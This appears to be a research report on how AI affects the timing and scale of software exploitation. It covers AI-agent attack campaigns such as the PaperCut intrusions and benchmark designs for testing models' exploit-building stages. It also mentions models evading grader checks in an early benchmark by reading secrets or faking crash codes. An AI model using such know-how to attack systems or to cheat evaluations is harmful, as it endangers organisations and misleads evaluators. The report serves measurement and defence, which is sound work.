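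The formula assumes that the stages follow one another. If the attacker spends ten of the 18 other days choosing targets while the exploit is still in development, the attack takes 30 days rather than 40 before any speedup. With the faster exploit it takes 18 days, because choosing targets now takes longer than developing the exploit, so the attack is only 1.7 times as fast.

A 2.2-fold speedup could easily go unnoticed in a catalogue. Suppose a flaw's recorded delay is four days, two until the attack and two more until CISA lists it. A 2.2 times faster attack would reduce the total to 2.9 days, which is still within the normal range of 2 to 5 days that Lbath and colleagues found. A delay of 200 days would fall to about 93, but this much larger reduction wouldn't appear in their series either, because it leaves out delays longer than 90 days.

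The recorded delay also depends only on the first attacker. Suppose one skilled group attacks two days after disclosure and 20 other groups need 40 days. If AI cuts the time those 20 groups need to 18.5 days, organisations that take a month to patch face 21 groups instead of one, but the recorded delay is still two days.

### The ratio of exploited to published flaws

If AI mainly adds to attackers' capacity, it should raise the number of exploited flaws more than it shortens the time from disclosure to exploit. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) compares the number of flaws newly added to VulnCheck's catalogue with the number of CVE records published in the same half-year. The ratio peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023 and had fallen to 1.4% by the first half of 2026.

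In the first half of 2026, exploited flaws increased by 10% and CVE records by 45%. The ratio of exploited flaws to CVE records was 1.4% in that half-year, so it must have been about 1.8% in the second half of 2025 (1.4% × 1.45 / 1.10). About two thirds of the decline since 2023 happened before disclosures surged in 2026.

The decline does show that the number of flaws attackers exploited didn't grow as fast as the number of new flaws. To keep the ratio steady, attackers would have had to exploit about 650 flaws in the first half of 2026, but VulnCheck recorded 495. If a shortage of exploit developers had been the main limit and AI had removed it by then, we would expect the number of exploited flaws to have risen by much more than 10%, unless attackers used the extra capacity to attack more victims through each flaw.

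The ratio divides exploited flaws of any age by newly published ones, so it falls whenever disclosures surge and some attacks come later. The number of exploited flaws rose while the ratio fell, so the decline doesn't show that attackers did less. It also doesn't measure the chance that attackers will eventually exploit a new flaw.

For example, suppose 25,000 flaws appear every half-year and attackers eventually exploit 2% of them, half of those in the half-year they appear and half later. Attackers then exploit 250 new and 250 old flaws each half-year, and the ratio of exploited flaws to new disclosures is 2%. If disclosures rise by 45% to 36,250, attackers exploit about 362 new flaws and the same 250 old ones. The ratio falls to 1.7%, although each flaw is as likely to be exploited as before. The number of exploited flaws rises by 22% in this example, but VulnCheck's count rose by only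 10%, so late attacks probably explain only part of the real decline. Many of the extra flaws may be of little use to attackers. Garrity thinks it is too early to tell whether exploitation will catch up.

### The PaperCut campaign

PaperCut makes software that schools, companies and governments use to manage printing. Greig (2026) reports in *PaperCut warns of hackers using printer management software flaw in attacks* that on 27 August 2026 the company released patches for two severe flaws and warned that attackers were already exploiting them. Someone had therefore found the flaws and built working exploits before the patches came out.

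On 31 August, an operator who probably speaks Russian began a separate campaign. *Agents Gone Wild*, an investigation by GreyNoise, which runs decoy computers across the internet, reports that the operator used AI to develop exploits, test them in a private laboratory and attack real servers. The operator started with an empty workspace and compromised the first victim less than four hours later. At one point, the operator compromised 11 organisations within 26 seconds. GreyNoise counted 440 compromised servers at 395 named organisations in 48 countries.

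AI performed much of the weaponization and operations in this campaign, but not the discovery. The best evidence comes from the operator's files, which the security company Blackpoint found in an open folder on the attacking server. Blackpoint's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes notes written in the voice of an assistant working for a user. The notes cover the comparison of patched and unpatched versions, laboratory tests, target lists and next steps. SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* (2026) adds that the agents used a DeepSeek model running in OpenAI's Codex software.

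The two investigations describe the human role differently. GreyNoise told SC Media that the "overwhelming majority of the tasks were autonomous", with a handful of apparent human interruptions. Blackpoint concluded that the campaign was "not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation". Both can be true, because a person can set the goal and step in a few times while agents carry out most of the tasks. When the AI-written exploits proved unreliable, the operator added a PaperCut exploit from Metasploit, a public collection of attack tools.

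This attacker compromised the first victim about 96 hours after disclosure, and the recorded work took less than four of those hours. The other 96% of the delay was the wait before work began (C in the earlier formula). Even if the AI had done all the work instantly, the delay would have been only about 4% shorter. GreyNoise had seen the same internet address attack products from five other makers since early July, so the operator may have been busy with other attacks.

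The campaign may be one of the clearest cases of AI speeding up an attack, but it wouldn't show up in any of the usual statistics, which are based on first attacks. Attackers had exploited both flaws before the AI agents started, so the campaign couldn't change the first attack date, the number of exploited flaws or the share of zero-days.

The later steps varied much more. The attackers harvested credentials from 280 of the 440 servers and obtained deeper system secrets from 147, but gained full control of the network at only 12 organisations. The fastest takeover took about five minutes, while others came days after the break-in because the operator took no action in between. In those delayed cases, at least, the pace depended more on a person's attention than on the agents' speed.

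Blackpoint also found a list of 291 failed targets from 1 September. In 60 cases the exploit had worked but the next step failed, and most of the others had failed earlier. AI helped the operator sort the failures by cause, change the code and try again. Blackpoint considers the human effort this saved more important than any new exploit technique. In attack records, the saving would appear as more victims per flaw.

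### An agent that used other people's exploits

In July 2026, Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 described a campaign in which an AI agent looked for vulnerable products, downloaded public exploit code and tried it against targets. The agent, which also used a DeepSeek model, did not build its own exploits. According to UT Austin's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, the operator sent a single instruction. When the agent got stuck on its first target, it compared ten product families by how widely they were used and picked another.

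This campaign needed little or no new work on exploits, because other people had already written them. The agent instead took over choosing what to attack, which could shorten the wait that made up most of the PaperCut delay. Attacks would then follow disclosure sooner, even if nobody built exploits any faster.

Unit 42 could read the agent's session logs because the agent had accidentally made its own files public. In both campaigns, we have detailed evidence of AI use because an operator was careless. More careful groups could use the same tools without leaving such evidence, so the small number of documented cases doesn't show that AI use is rare.

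### The PHP flaws and Google's discovery

In October 2026, two PHP flaws, together called PHP2Shell, leaked before their patches were ready. Amazon's decoy servers recorded the first attempts to exploit them on 17 October, four days before the patches were released. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that mass attempts began shortly after the release.

Other observers recorded different dates. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes a smaller group of decoys that first received a suspicious request about 16 hours before the patch. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) dates the first related activity on its sensors to about five hours before the CVE record appeared, and the first successful break-in to a week later.

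| Event | Time from CVE publication (21 October) |
|---|---|
| First attempt on Amazon's decoys | About −4 days |
| First suspicious request on OffSeq's decoys | −16 hours |
| First related activity on GreyNoise's sensors | −5 hours |
| CISA listing | +5 days |
| First successful break-in on a GreyNoise sensor | +6.6 days |

A series that uses CISA's listing date would date the attack to five days after disclosure, even though attempts had begun nine days before the listing. This supports the explanation that catalogues misdate attacks. But the earliest dates may be too early to mark weaponization, because OffSeq's decoys couldn't show whether an exploit worked, and the more specific of the two kinds of request it tracked didn't arrive until about two and a half hours after the CVE record.

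By 28 October, GreyNoise had counted 209,276 exploitation attempts and two successful break-ins on its sensors. These counts don't give a success rate because some sensors may not have been vulnerable, but *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (Fadilpašić, 2026) also reports "limited success" for the attackers. Defenders or the difficulty of the exploit may have kept most attempts from succeeding. Still, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that hackers linked to China used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls and break into a network connected to the US government.

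In the PHP case, defenders at Wiz used AI models to find one of the flaws, but there is no comparable evidence that the attackers used AI. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, wrote that AI makes it cheaper to turn patches and advisories into exploits, but this was a general remark, not a finding about who wrote the PHP exploits. The first exploitation attempts also came before the patches, so those attackers can't have started from them.

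A tool that Google discovered in November is more directly relevant to weaponization. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) describes it as an AI framework designed to analyse patches and generate exploits from them. Anthropic tested the same task on Firefox and Windows. The tool's design is evidence that somebody wanted to automate weaponization. To conclude that it sped up attacks, we would also need evidence of victims and of the time from each patch to the first use of an exploit.

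### The a16z argument

In *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, Ezra and Zhang (2026) argue that for 20 years the main limit on attackers was the time and expertise needed to turn a flaw into a working exploit. They write that in 2025 and 2026 this work became cheap and began to take minutes or hours, while patching got no faster. They expect outbreaks like WannaCry, with the worst damage to systems that are hard to update, but not a general collapse of the internet or the power grid.

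They wrote the essay for a16z, a venture capital firm. A day later, *Defense in Depth, Rebuilt for Machine Speed* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) presented "six generational opportunities" and argued that the most important products will protect systems whose owners can't patch quickly. Investors looking for such products have a financial stake in the diagnosis, which doesn't make it wrong but is a good reason to check the evidence.

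The estimate that an exploit used to take 22 days to develop is a median from a RAND study, and it covers only one group's successful exploits. The same study suggests that, for zero-days, finding the vulnerability took longer than writing the exploit.

Ezra and Zhang also use Mandiant's falling average and describe it as the time from disclosure to attack, although Mandiant counts from the patch. They concede that attacks were already coming ahead of patches "before agentic AI existed", so the average can't show that AI removed the bottleneck.

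To support the claim that attackers lacked time, they cite the statistic that attackers have exploited only about 6% of published flaws, and they quote a researcher at Epoch AI. The researcher was discussing a different gap, between the number of flaws rated critical in 2025 and the much smaller number that CISA listed that year. The share of exploited flaws would also be low if most flaws were useless to attackers or if stolen passwords offered an easier way in.

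The essay gets the main PaperCut numbers right but leaves out that other attackers were already exploiting the flaws at disclosure. By GreyNoise's count, the agents mostly followed a list of 28 countries to avoid, which the essay claims they ignored. Only 20 of the 440 compromised servers were in those countries. Sixteen of those were in Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and Zimbabwe, which Blackpoint says the operator excluded again in a later instruction.

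Ezra and Zhang write that attempts to exploit the PHP vulnerability began four days before disclosure and 12 hours before the fix. The patches and the CVE record both came out on 21 October, so by the fix they can't mean the release of the patches. They may mean an earlier step in preparing them.

WannaCry shows what happened when attackers suddenly no longer had to develop an exploit themselves. An exploit developed by the US National Security Agency leaked about a month after Microsoft released its patch, which clearly made the outbreak easier. But the worm didn't strike until about a month after the leak, so operations and waiting took considerable time even with a working exploit available.

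Most attackers had already had free exploits for years. Ezra and Zhang acknowledge that Metasploit made existing exploits easy to use, and argue that someone still had to write them. But 95% of the attempts that Pauley and colleagues recorded came after an exploit was public, so weaponization can't have limited most of them.

The essay contains a better explanation. Ezra and Zhang write that every step needed a person, from scouting a network to getting paid, and that small organisations escaped hands-on attacks because they weren't worth anyone's time. They add that two of the largest incidents of autumn 2026 needed no new flaw. On this view, skilled labour was scarce throughout the attack, and exploit writing was just the easiest part to measure. The PaperCut campaign fits this view well, because AI helped at nearly every step after discovery.

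### Observations that would separate the explanations

If slow adoption explains the flat series, delays should change once attackers can download capable models, which is roughly September 2026 based on GLM-5.3 and similar open models. From the end of June 2027, an analyst could compare flaws published between September and December 2026 with those from the same months of 2025, using the number and share that attackers exploited within 7, 30 and 180 days. If only the 180-day figures rise, the fastest attacks probably had little room to get faster. If nothing changes, slow adoption becomes a less convincing explanation, though attackers might still prefer other ways of breaking in.

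We need the dates of both the first working exploit and the first attack to tell whether operations or slow adoption of AI is limiting attacks. In the 40-day example, the exploit appears on the first day instead of day 22, but the attack still follows 18 days later, which would point to operations as the new limit. If neither the time from disclosure to exploit nor the time from exploit to attack changes, attackers and exploit writers probably aren't using AI much. If the time from exploit to attack also shrinks, AI is speeding up operations too, as it seems to have done in the PaperCut campaign.

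Researchers can check the catalogues' dates by repeating Pauley and colleagues' search of stored traffic every year with the same kind of decoys. A growing gap between first attempts and catalogue dates would mean attacks were speeding up but the catalogue dates didn't reflect it. If the delay from disclosure to first attempt stayed flat in the traffic too, misdating couldn't be the main explanation.

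Measuring attackers' capacity requires counting exploited flaws and victims per flaw, using sources that stay the same over time. It would also help to measure how long attackers take to compromise 100 organisations through a flaw, because one early attack can't determine that time. The PaperCut operator reached 395 organisations within nine days of starting work. If such campaigns become common while the number of exploited flaws stays level, attackers are using AI to reach more victims rather than to exploit more flaws.

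If defenders were succeeding, the gap between attempts and break-ins would grow. Decoys that run real software on a typical patching schedule could measure this better than decoys that only record requests. If attempts on the decoys running real software increased tenfold but break-ins stayed level, defenders would be keeping up with the attacks.

More logs like those from the PaperCut operator would be the most direct evidence. They time each stage separately, so they give both *f* and *s*, and how long the attacker waited before starting. Twenty such logs could be more useful for identifying the bottleneck than thousands of catalogue dates, although attackers who leave their files open may be slower or less skilled than those who don't.

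## Designing evaluations that test each stage

Attackers rarely leave logs showing how long every stage of their work took, but evaluators can collect similar data by testing a model on one stage at a time. They isolate each stage by varying what the model receives at the start and what it has to produce.

### A grid of inputs and outputs

An evaluation can give the model only a program's code, or add a vague hint, the public advisory, the patch, a proof of concept or a finished exploit. It can require the model to report where the flaw is, trigger it, build a working exploit or complete an intrusion. The table lists the work each combination leaves to the model, dividing weaponization into triggering a flaw and gaining control through it.

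| Model receives | Location | Trigger | Working exploit | Completed intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | Discovery | Discovery, triggering | Discovery, triggering, control | All stages |
| Vague hint | Part of discovery | Part of discovery, triggering | Part of discovery, triggering, control | Part of discovery and all later stages |
| Advisory | Little | Triggering | Triggering, control | Triggering, control, operations |
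| Patch | None | Triggering | Triggering, control | Triggering, control, operations |
| Proof of concept | None | None | Control | Control, operations |
| Working exploit | None | None | None | Operations |

The difference between two cells shows how much one stage limits the model. If a model builds many more exploits from patches than from code alone, its main obstacle is finding the flaws. The 2024 GPT-4 agent had this problem, since it rarely succeeded without a description of the flaw. If a model triggers most flaws from their patches but exploits few of them, its obstacle is gaining control.

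One end-to-end score can't show this. In the following invented example, two new models improve on an old one:

| Task | Old model | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code to location | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Patch to trigger | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Proof of concept to working exploit | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| Patch to working exploit | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Code to working exploit | 4% | 12% | 12% |

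Models X and Y both triple the end-to-end score, from 4% to 12%, but X does it by finding more flaws and Y by gaining control more often. An attacker who works from patches would get no help from X but could build three times as many exploits with Y.

The example multiplies the success rates, which is correct only if hard-to-find flaws are no harder to exploit than the others. Evaluators should therefore use the same flaws in every cell and publish the result for each flaw. They should also start every model from the same proofs of concept. If each model is tested only on exploiting the flaws it triggered itself, a weak model may be tested on an easier set than a strong one.

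### Where existing tests fit

The descriptions in Epoch AI's analysis and in Lee and Brumley's *ExploitBench* (2026) are enough to place most of the well-known tests:

| Test | Model receives | Model must produce | Work tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (1,507 flaws) | Description | Crash that the patched version doesn't have | Triggering |
| CVE-Bench with a description (40 web applications) | Running website and description | Harmful effect, such as access to files | Weaponization |
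| CVE-Bench without a description | Running website, no source code | The same | Discovery and weaponization |
| BountyBench (40 web bounties) | Depends on the task | Detection, exploit or patch, scored separately | Discovery and weaponization, separately |
| ExploitBench (41 flaws) | Description and patch | Up to full control, in 16 steps | Triggering and control, separately |
| ExploitGym (898 flaws) | Description and proof of concept | Working exploit | Control |
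| The UK's network ranges | Access to a network | Completed intrusion | Mostly operations, or all stages |

When the model isn't given a description of the vulnerability, CVE-Bench tests discovery by having it probe a website from outside. The result doesn't show how well the model would find flaws by reading code.

ExploitBench covers several cells at once because it records how far a model gets with each flaw. The counts below combine three runs per flaw, without any coaching during the run:

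| Step reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gained some control inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Got past the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Gained full control | 18 | 0 | 0 |

(The total of 21 exploits for Mythos Preview in earlier comparisons includes a second set of runs, with coaching.)

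The public models gained partial control with about half of the flaws they could trigger, and got past the sandbox with almost none of those. Mythos Preview got past the sandbox with 21 of the 35 flaws (60%) that gave it partial control. This was its lowest success rate at any step, so the sandbox was still its main obstacle, although a much smaller one than for the other models. Lee and Brumley write that Mythos Preview had no such boundary on the 21 flaws, but those are by definition the flaws where it got past the sandbox.

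*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) lets evaluators withhold the description, the proof of concept or the patch separately. By default, the model gets the description and the proof of concept. Running the same 898 flaws with less information would fill several rows of the grid. This would be better than comparing scores from different benchmarks, because both the flaws and the task differ between them. Many of the 520 ExploitGym flaws in ordinary programs come from CyberGym, so an evaluator could already compare triggering and control on the same flaws.

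### Whether discovery has a test yet

In June 2026, Epoch AI found that no unsaturated benchmark measured how well models find vulnerabilities in source code. The closest it knew of was an unpublished Anthropic test in which models had to find flaws and then exploit them, with a crash as the lowest level of success. Mythos 5 triggered a crash in 80% of cases, Mythos Preview in 76.7% and Opus 4.8 in 61.5%. These scores leave some room for improvement, but they measure finding a flaw and triggering it together.

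Four newer benchmarks are aimed at discovery:

- *HoF-Bench* (2026) tests whether systems can rediscover flaws that the company AISLE found with AI and disclosed. AISLE employed or was affiliated with everyone who wrote it, and also designed the scanner used for reference.
- *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026) tests whether agents can locate flaws in whole code repositories.
- *SWE-Test* (2026) treats discovery as a combination of understanding code, exploring paths through it and learning from feedback. In one mode, the model gets the source code and a chosen point in it, and has to predict an input that reaches that point.
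- *X.js* (2026) is a live benchmark for one class of flaw in programs written for Node.js, in which untrusted input reaches a dangerous operation.

Epoch AI's finding therefore no longer describes the tests that exist, but it isn't yet clear that the problem is solved. All four benchmarks came out between July and October, and a new test fills the gap only if the best current models score well below its maximum. Some also cover only part of the work. In the *SWE-Test* mode described above, for example, the model doesn't have to decide where to look, which is much of the difficulty in a large program. Irregular's tests on real targets left room for scores higher than GPT-6 Astra's, but they mix discovery with exploitation.

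A discovery test also has to count false alarms, since a model that flagged every function would find every flaw. Suppose two models each search 20 programs that contain one known flaw apiece. The first model files 15 reports and finds 12 of the flaws, while the second files 300 reports and finds 14. The second model finds two more flaws, but someone has to read 20 times as many reports.

Lbath and colleagues judge how well a system finds flaws by the share of its reports that a maintainer or another independent party confirms, because nobody knows how many flaws the system has missed in real software. A test with known flaws can measure what was missed, but descriptions of those flaws may be in the model's training data. It makes sense to measure missed flaws on older copies of programs and confirmed reports on current code, with the same budget for every model. The evaluator can also add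 copies in which the flaw is already fixed. A model that still reports the flaw in those copies is probably matching a suspicious pattern or repeating the CVE record.

### Attacks on whole networks

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges. The AI model being tested starts with access to the network and has to attack it without help. In AISI's earlier capture-the-flag tests, a model exploited a weakness to retrieve a hidden string. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that AISI moved to ranges because those tests were too simple and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

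The Last Ones is a 32-step range that runs from exploring a network to taking it over, and AISI deliberately included a weak route in it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts.

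Another range, Cooling Tower, shows why evaluators should record where a model fails. It simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed it, but the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure didn't show whether it could attack the industrial part. The newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts.

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presented results from AISI's hardest cyber range. Zero Energy represents a company that does sensitive research, and nobody planted an attack route through it. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the range in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July, failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.

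Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. Since both models always succeed, future versions can be compared on this range only by time and cost.

Zero Energy is strong evidence that a model can attack a fairly well-protected network from start to finish. But it can't show which stage improved, because the models did original security research, built tools and moved through the network in the same run. The systems also lacked patches released from September 2026 onward, so some of their flaws may already have been public.

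The starting point was also easier than AISI had intended. A configuration error let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, though they still had no login credentials. AISI plans to run the next version from two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Comparing the two results, as the grid requires, would measure how hard it is to break in.

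### Testing the stages that cost attackers most

Evaluations that include only tasks a program can grade automatically may miss the tasks that hold attackers back. For its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind started from attacks instead. It analysed over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks that Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued. It selected seven typical attack chains and looked for the phases where AI could reduce attackers' costs most. It then wrote 50 challenges that cover different phases.

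How much a model saves an attacker depends on the cost of the stage as well as the model's score. If an attack costs $50,000, with $15,000 for the exploit and $35,000 for operations, a model that can do 90% of the exploit work saves at most $13,500. A model that can do only 40% of the operations saves up to $14,000.

The estimates of how much time each stage takes are the weak point of this analysis. The catalogue shows where Google has noticed attackers trying AI, which may differ from where attackers spend most of their time. Records of hours per stage, such as the PaperCut operator's files, would be a better basis for the analysis.

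### Choosing the flaws

An evaluator who wants to compare results with attack records needs to include vulnerabilities that are easy to exploit as well as hard ones. ExploitBench and ExploitGym consist mostly of memory corruption and similar flaws, which suits a test of difficult exploits. But attackers also often use command injection and missing authentication, which take little work to exploit, so a model's score on memory flaws can triple without much effect on those attacks.

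The mix of flaws also affects which model looks better. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 120, but GPT-5.5 led 22 to 12 on Linux kernel flaws. Kernel flaws make up only about a fifth of the benchmark, so the total mostly reflects ordinary programs. The simplest fix is to choose a fixed number of flaws from each class and report each class separately.

Combined results for even a narrow class of vulnerabilities can hide differences between types of flaw. In ExploitBench, several public models gained partial control through flaws in V8's handling of WebAssembly, a compact format for web programs, but none did so through flaws in its just-in-time compiler, which translates JavaScript while it runs. Mythos Preview gained full control through both types.

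The flaws should also be newer than the model's training data. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on the test that OpenAI built from newer V8 flaws, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

Memorized exploits could explain the gap, but the new flaws may also be harder. To separate these explanations, an evaluator can test an older model whose training data ends before either set of flaws became public. If the older model also does much worse on the new set, the new flaws are harder. If it does about equally well on both, GPT-6 Astra's 100% result probably depends partly on material in its training data.

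### Defences, budgets and repeated attempts

Wang and colleagues ran ExploitGym with common protections switched off, then repeated the successful tasks with the protections on. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45, GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21 and GPT-5.4's from 54 to 3. The protections clearly help, but the experiment probably exaggerates their effect. Each task had only one attempt, so some of the original successes were lucky and would not have been repeated on a second attempt, even without protections. Repeating the same tasks with the protections still off would show how many.

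Realistic network defences include people who watch for intruders. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, so the models could attract attention without consequences. Irregular's shorter tests suggest this matters. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on exploitation, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94%. It scored 52% on avoiding detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

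Evaluators also have to decide when a run ends. ExploitGym's main results use a two-hour limit, which penalizes models that run on slow or busy servers. Lee and Brumley instead allow 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one action, because the number of turns models took in two hours varied about eightfold. Turns are fairer for comparing ability, but an attacker cares about hours and dollars. Evaluators should record turns, hours and dollars, and plot the share of flaws exploited against each.

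Such a curve can show more than the final score. In ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 exploited about 15 flaws in the first half hour and almost none in the next five and a half hours. Mythos Preview was still exploiting new ones well after two hours. The curve should keep every flaw in the denominator and mark whether each failed run reached the limit or the model ended it early. Opus 4.7 spent an average of only 14 minutes per task, often because it concluded that the flaw couldn't be exploited.

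Encouraging a model to continue can raise or lower its score. When Lee and Brumley's software did this during runs, the number of flaws through which GPT-5.5 gained partial control rose from 13 to 22. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the number fell from 16 to 8, partly because more runs ended in technical failures. Evaluations should therefore report results with and without prompting separately.

The cost per exploit has to include failed runs. GPT-5.5's successful ExploitGym runs cost $23 on average, but its average over all tasks was about $35. It produced 120 exploits from 898 tasks, so each exploit cost about $259, eleven times the average cost of a successful run.

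Another common mismatch is the number of attempts. Among the tests that Epoch AI collected, some scores allow one attempt per task, while others count a success in any of 8, 12 or 16 attempts. If a model succeeds in 10% of independent attempts, its score is 10% with one attempt, 57% with 8 and 81% with 16. The 16-attempt score may matter to a defender, since an attacker can often try again. But the one-attempt score is the relevant one when an attacker has only one chance before the target notices.

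### Human baselines and historical delays

Few tests measure how long people need for the same task. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a person 20 hours, but it based this on judging the steps rather than on a timed trial. Some news coverage of Zero Energy compared the model's fastest run, just over five hours, with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9 points out that this compares the time taken to pass a test with the time taken to build it.

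Prices give another rough comparison. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for a flaw like those in ExploitBench. Mythos Preview's runs cost about $204 each, so three runs on each of 41 flaws cost about $25,000, or about $1,400 for each of the 18 exploits. But Google chose the size of the bounty, and it doesn't measure how many hours the winner worked or how many others tried and failed.

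A controlled trial with human experts would be a proper baseline, but it would be expensive. If three experts each spent up to 40 hours on each of 30 flaws, the study could take 3,600 hours, or $360,000 at $100 an hour. Using a random subset of the tasks would cost less. Testing people who work with the model would also be useful, since many attackers would use it that way. Zorz notes that AISI didn't measure this for Zero Energy.

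Historical delays are free and exist for thousands of flaws, so they can help sort tasks by difficulty. An evaluator could take flaws in the same product with similar severity, count the days from each patch to the first public working exploit, and divide the flaws into fast, medium and slow groups. If experts then take longer to exploit a few flaws from the slow group than a few from the fast group, the sorting is probably good enough for choosing a balanced set of tasks.

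The delay from disclosure to exploit can't replace working hours as the human baseline, because it includes the time before anyone starts. For example, one flaw might have a delay of three days and another a delay of 30. If exploit writers waited two days before starting on each, the work took one day for the first and 28 days for the second. If they waited 29 days before starting on the second, the work took one day for both. In the PaperCut campaign, nearly all of the delay was waiting. Using that delay as the baseline would count the waiting as work and greatly overstate how much AI speeds it up.

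The same example shows that even the order can be wrong when some flaws attract more interest than others. Flaws with no public exploit can't be placed in the order, since they may be hard to exploit or just unattractive to attackers. A model may also do well on the "easy" group because it has seen the answers, since exploits that appeared soon after disclosure have had more time to spread across the internet and into training data. Only tests on flaws newer than the training data avoid this problem.

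### How many flaws a test needs

In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos Preview exploited eight of 18 flaws and Opus 4.8 exploited two. A standard 95% confidence interval for *k* successes in *n* tasks runs between

(*k* + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + 0.96)) / (*n* + 3.84)

The interval is about 25% to 66% for eight of 18 and about 3% to 33% for two of 18. Because these intervals overlap, the true difference could be much smaller than the measured fourfold one.

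Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equal, however. If these two were equally good and had faced separate sets of flaws, the probability of a difference at least this large would be about 6%. But they faced the same flaws, so the results can be compared flaw by flaw. If Mythos Preview exploited both of the flaws that Opus 4.8 did, it was ahead on six flaws and behind on none, and the probability drops to about 3%. If they exploited entirely different flaws, it was ahead on eight and behind on two, and the probability is about 11%. The totals don't show how many flaws both models exploited, which is a good reason to publish results for each flaw.

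The number of flaws needed depends strongly on the size of the difference. The table shows how many each model needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level, if the models face separate sets of flaws:

| True success rates | Flaws per model |
|---|---|
| 11% and 44% | About 25 |
| 40% and 60% | About 95 |
| 40% and 50% | About 385 |

A set of 41 flaws is therefore large enough to detect a jump like the one from Opus 4.8 to Mythos Preview, but too small to detect most differences between rival models. Testing both models on the same flaws usually reduces the number needed.

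Perfect and zero scores are also uncertain. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on Zero Energy, but its true success rate on that network could be as low as 76%, and the result is weak evidence about other networks. Opus 4.8 succeeded on none of 21 Windows flaws, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%.

Testing a model on more flaws helps more than running it more times on the same flaws. Suppose an evaluator makes 50 attempts at each of 18 flaws, and the correlation between two attempts at the same flaw is 0.5. The 900 attempts provide about as much information as 35 independent tasks (900 / (1 + 49 × 0.5)). Repeating attempts is the right way to measure how reliably a model exploits a given flaw, but not to measure how many flaws it can exploit.

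### Signs of a misleading result

- The model succeeds through the wrong flaw. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 retrieved the secret in 210 tasks but used the intended flaw in only 120. Wang and colleagues had AI judges check this and compared them with human experts on 58 runs. One judge agreed with the experts every time, while the other wrongly accepted two exploits.
- A crash counts even if it has nothing to do with the flaw in the description. Epoch AI suspects this of CyberGym, because its instructions don't make clear that the model must use the given flaw. Anthropic reports that leading models cause some crash in at least 95% of the tasks.
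- Models that differ greatly elsewhere have almost the same score. *GLM-5.3* gives CyberGym scores between 83% and 85% for that model, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although GPT-5.6 Sol exploited about twice as many ExploitGym flaws as GLM-5.3 within two hours.
- The highest possible score is unknown. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, which sounds far from the limit. If about 65% of the flaws can be exploited, as its developers' estimate implies, the model has already exploited about two thirds of those.
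- The exploit closely resembles a public one, or success drops sharply for flaws disclosed after the training data ends.
- Failures are really refusals. GPT-5.4 refused 36 ExploitGym tasks and GLM-5.1 refused 23. With OpenAI's usual safety filters on, 88.2% of GPT-5.5's runs ended before the model took any action. Such a result measures the safeguards, which is useful, but it isn't a measure of ability.
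- The model could have cheated the grader. In early versions of ExploitBench, a program could read the grader's secrets from the disk or imitate a crash by exiting with the right code. Lee and Brumley blocked both methods and also search the logs for other kinds of cheating.

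## Setting capability thresholds from the evidence

To set a capability threshold, a developer has to judge which stage of an attack limits attackers, because a model can look dangerous at one stage and harmless at another.

### What the developers have committed to

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for cybersecurity:

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
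|---|---|---|
| High | Remove existing bottlenecks to scaling cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Secure the model, add safeguards against misuse before release, and guard against the model's own unauthorised actions before large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

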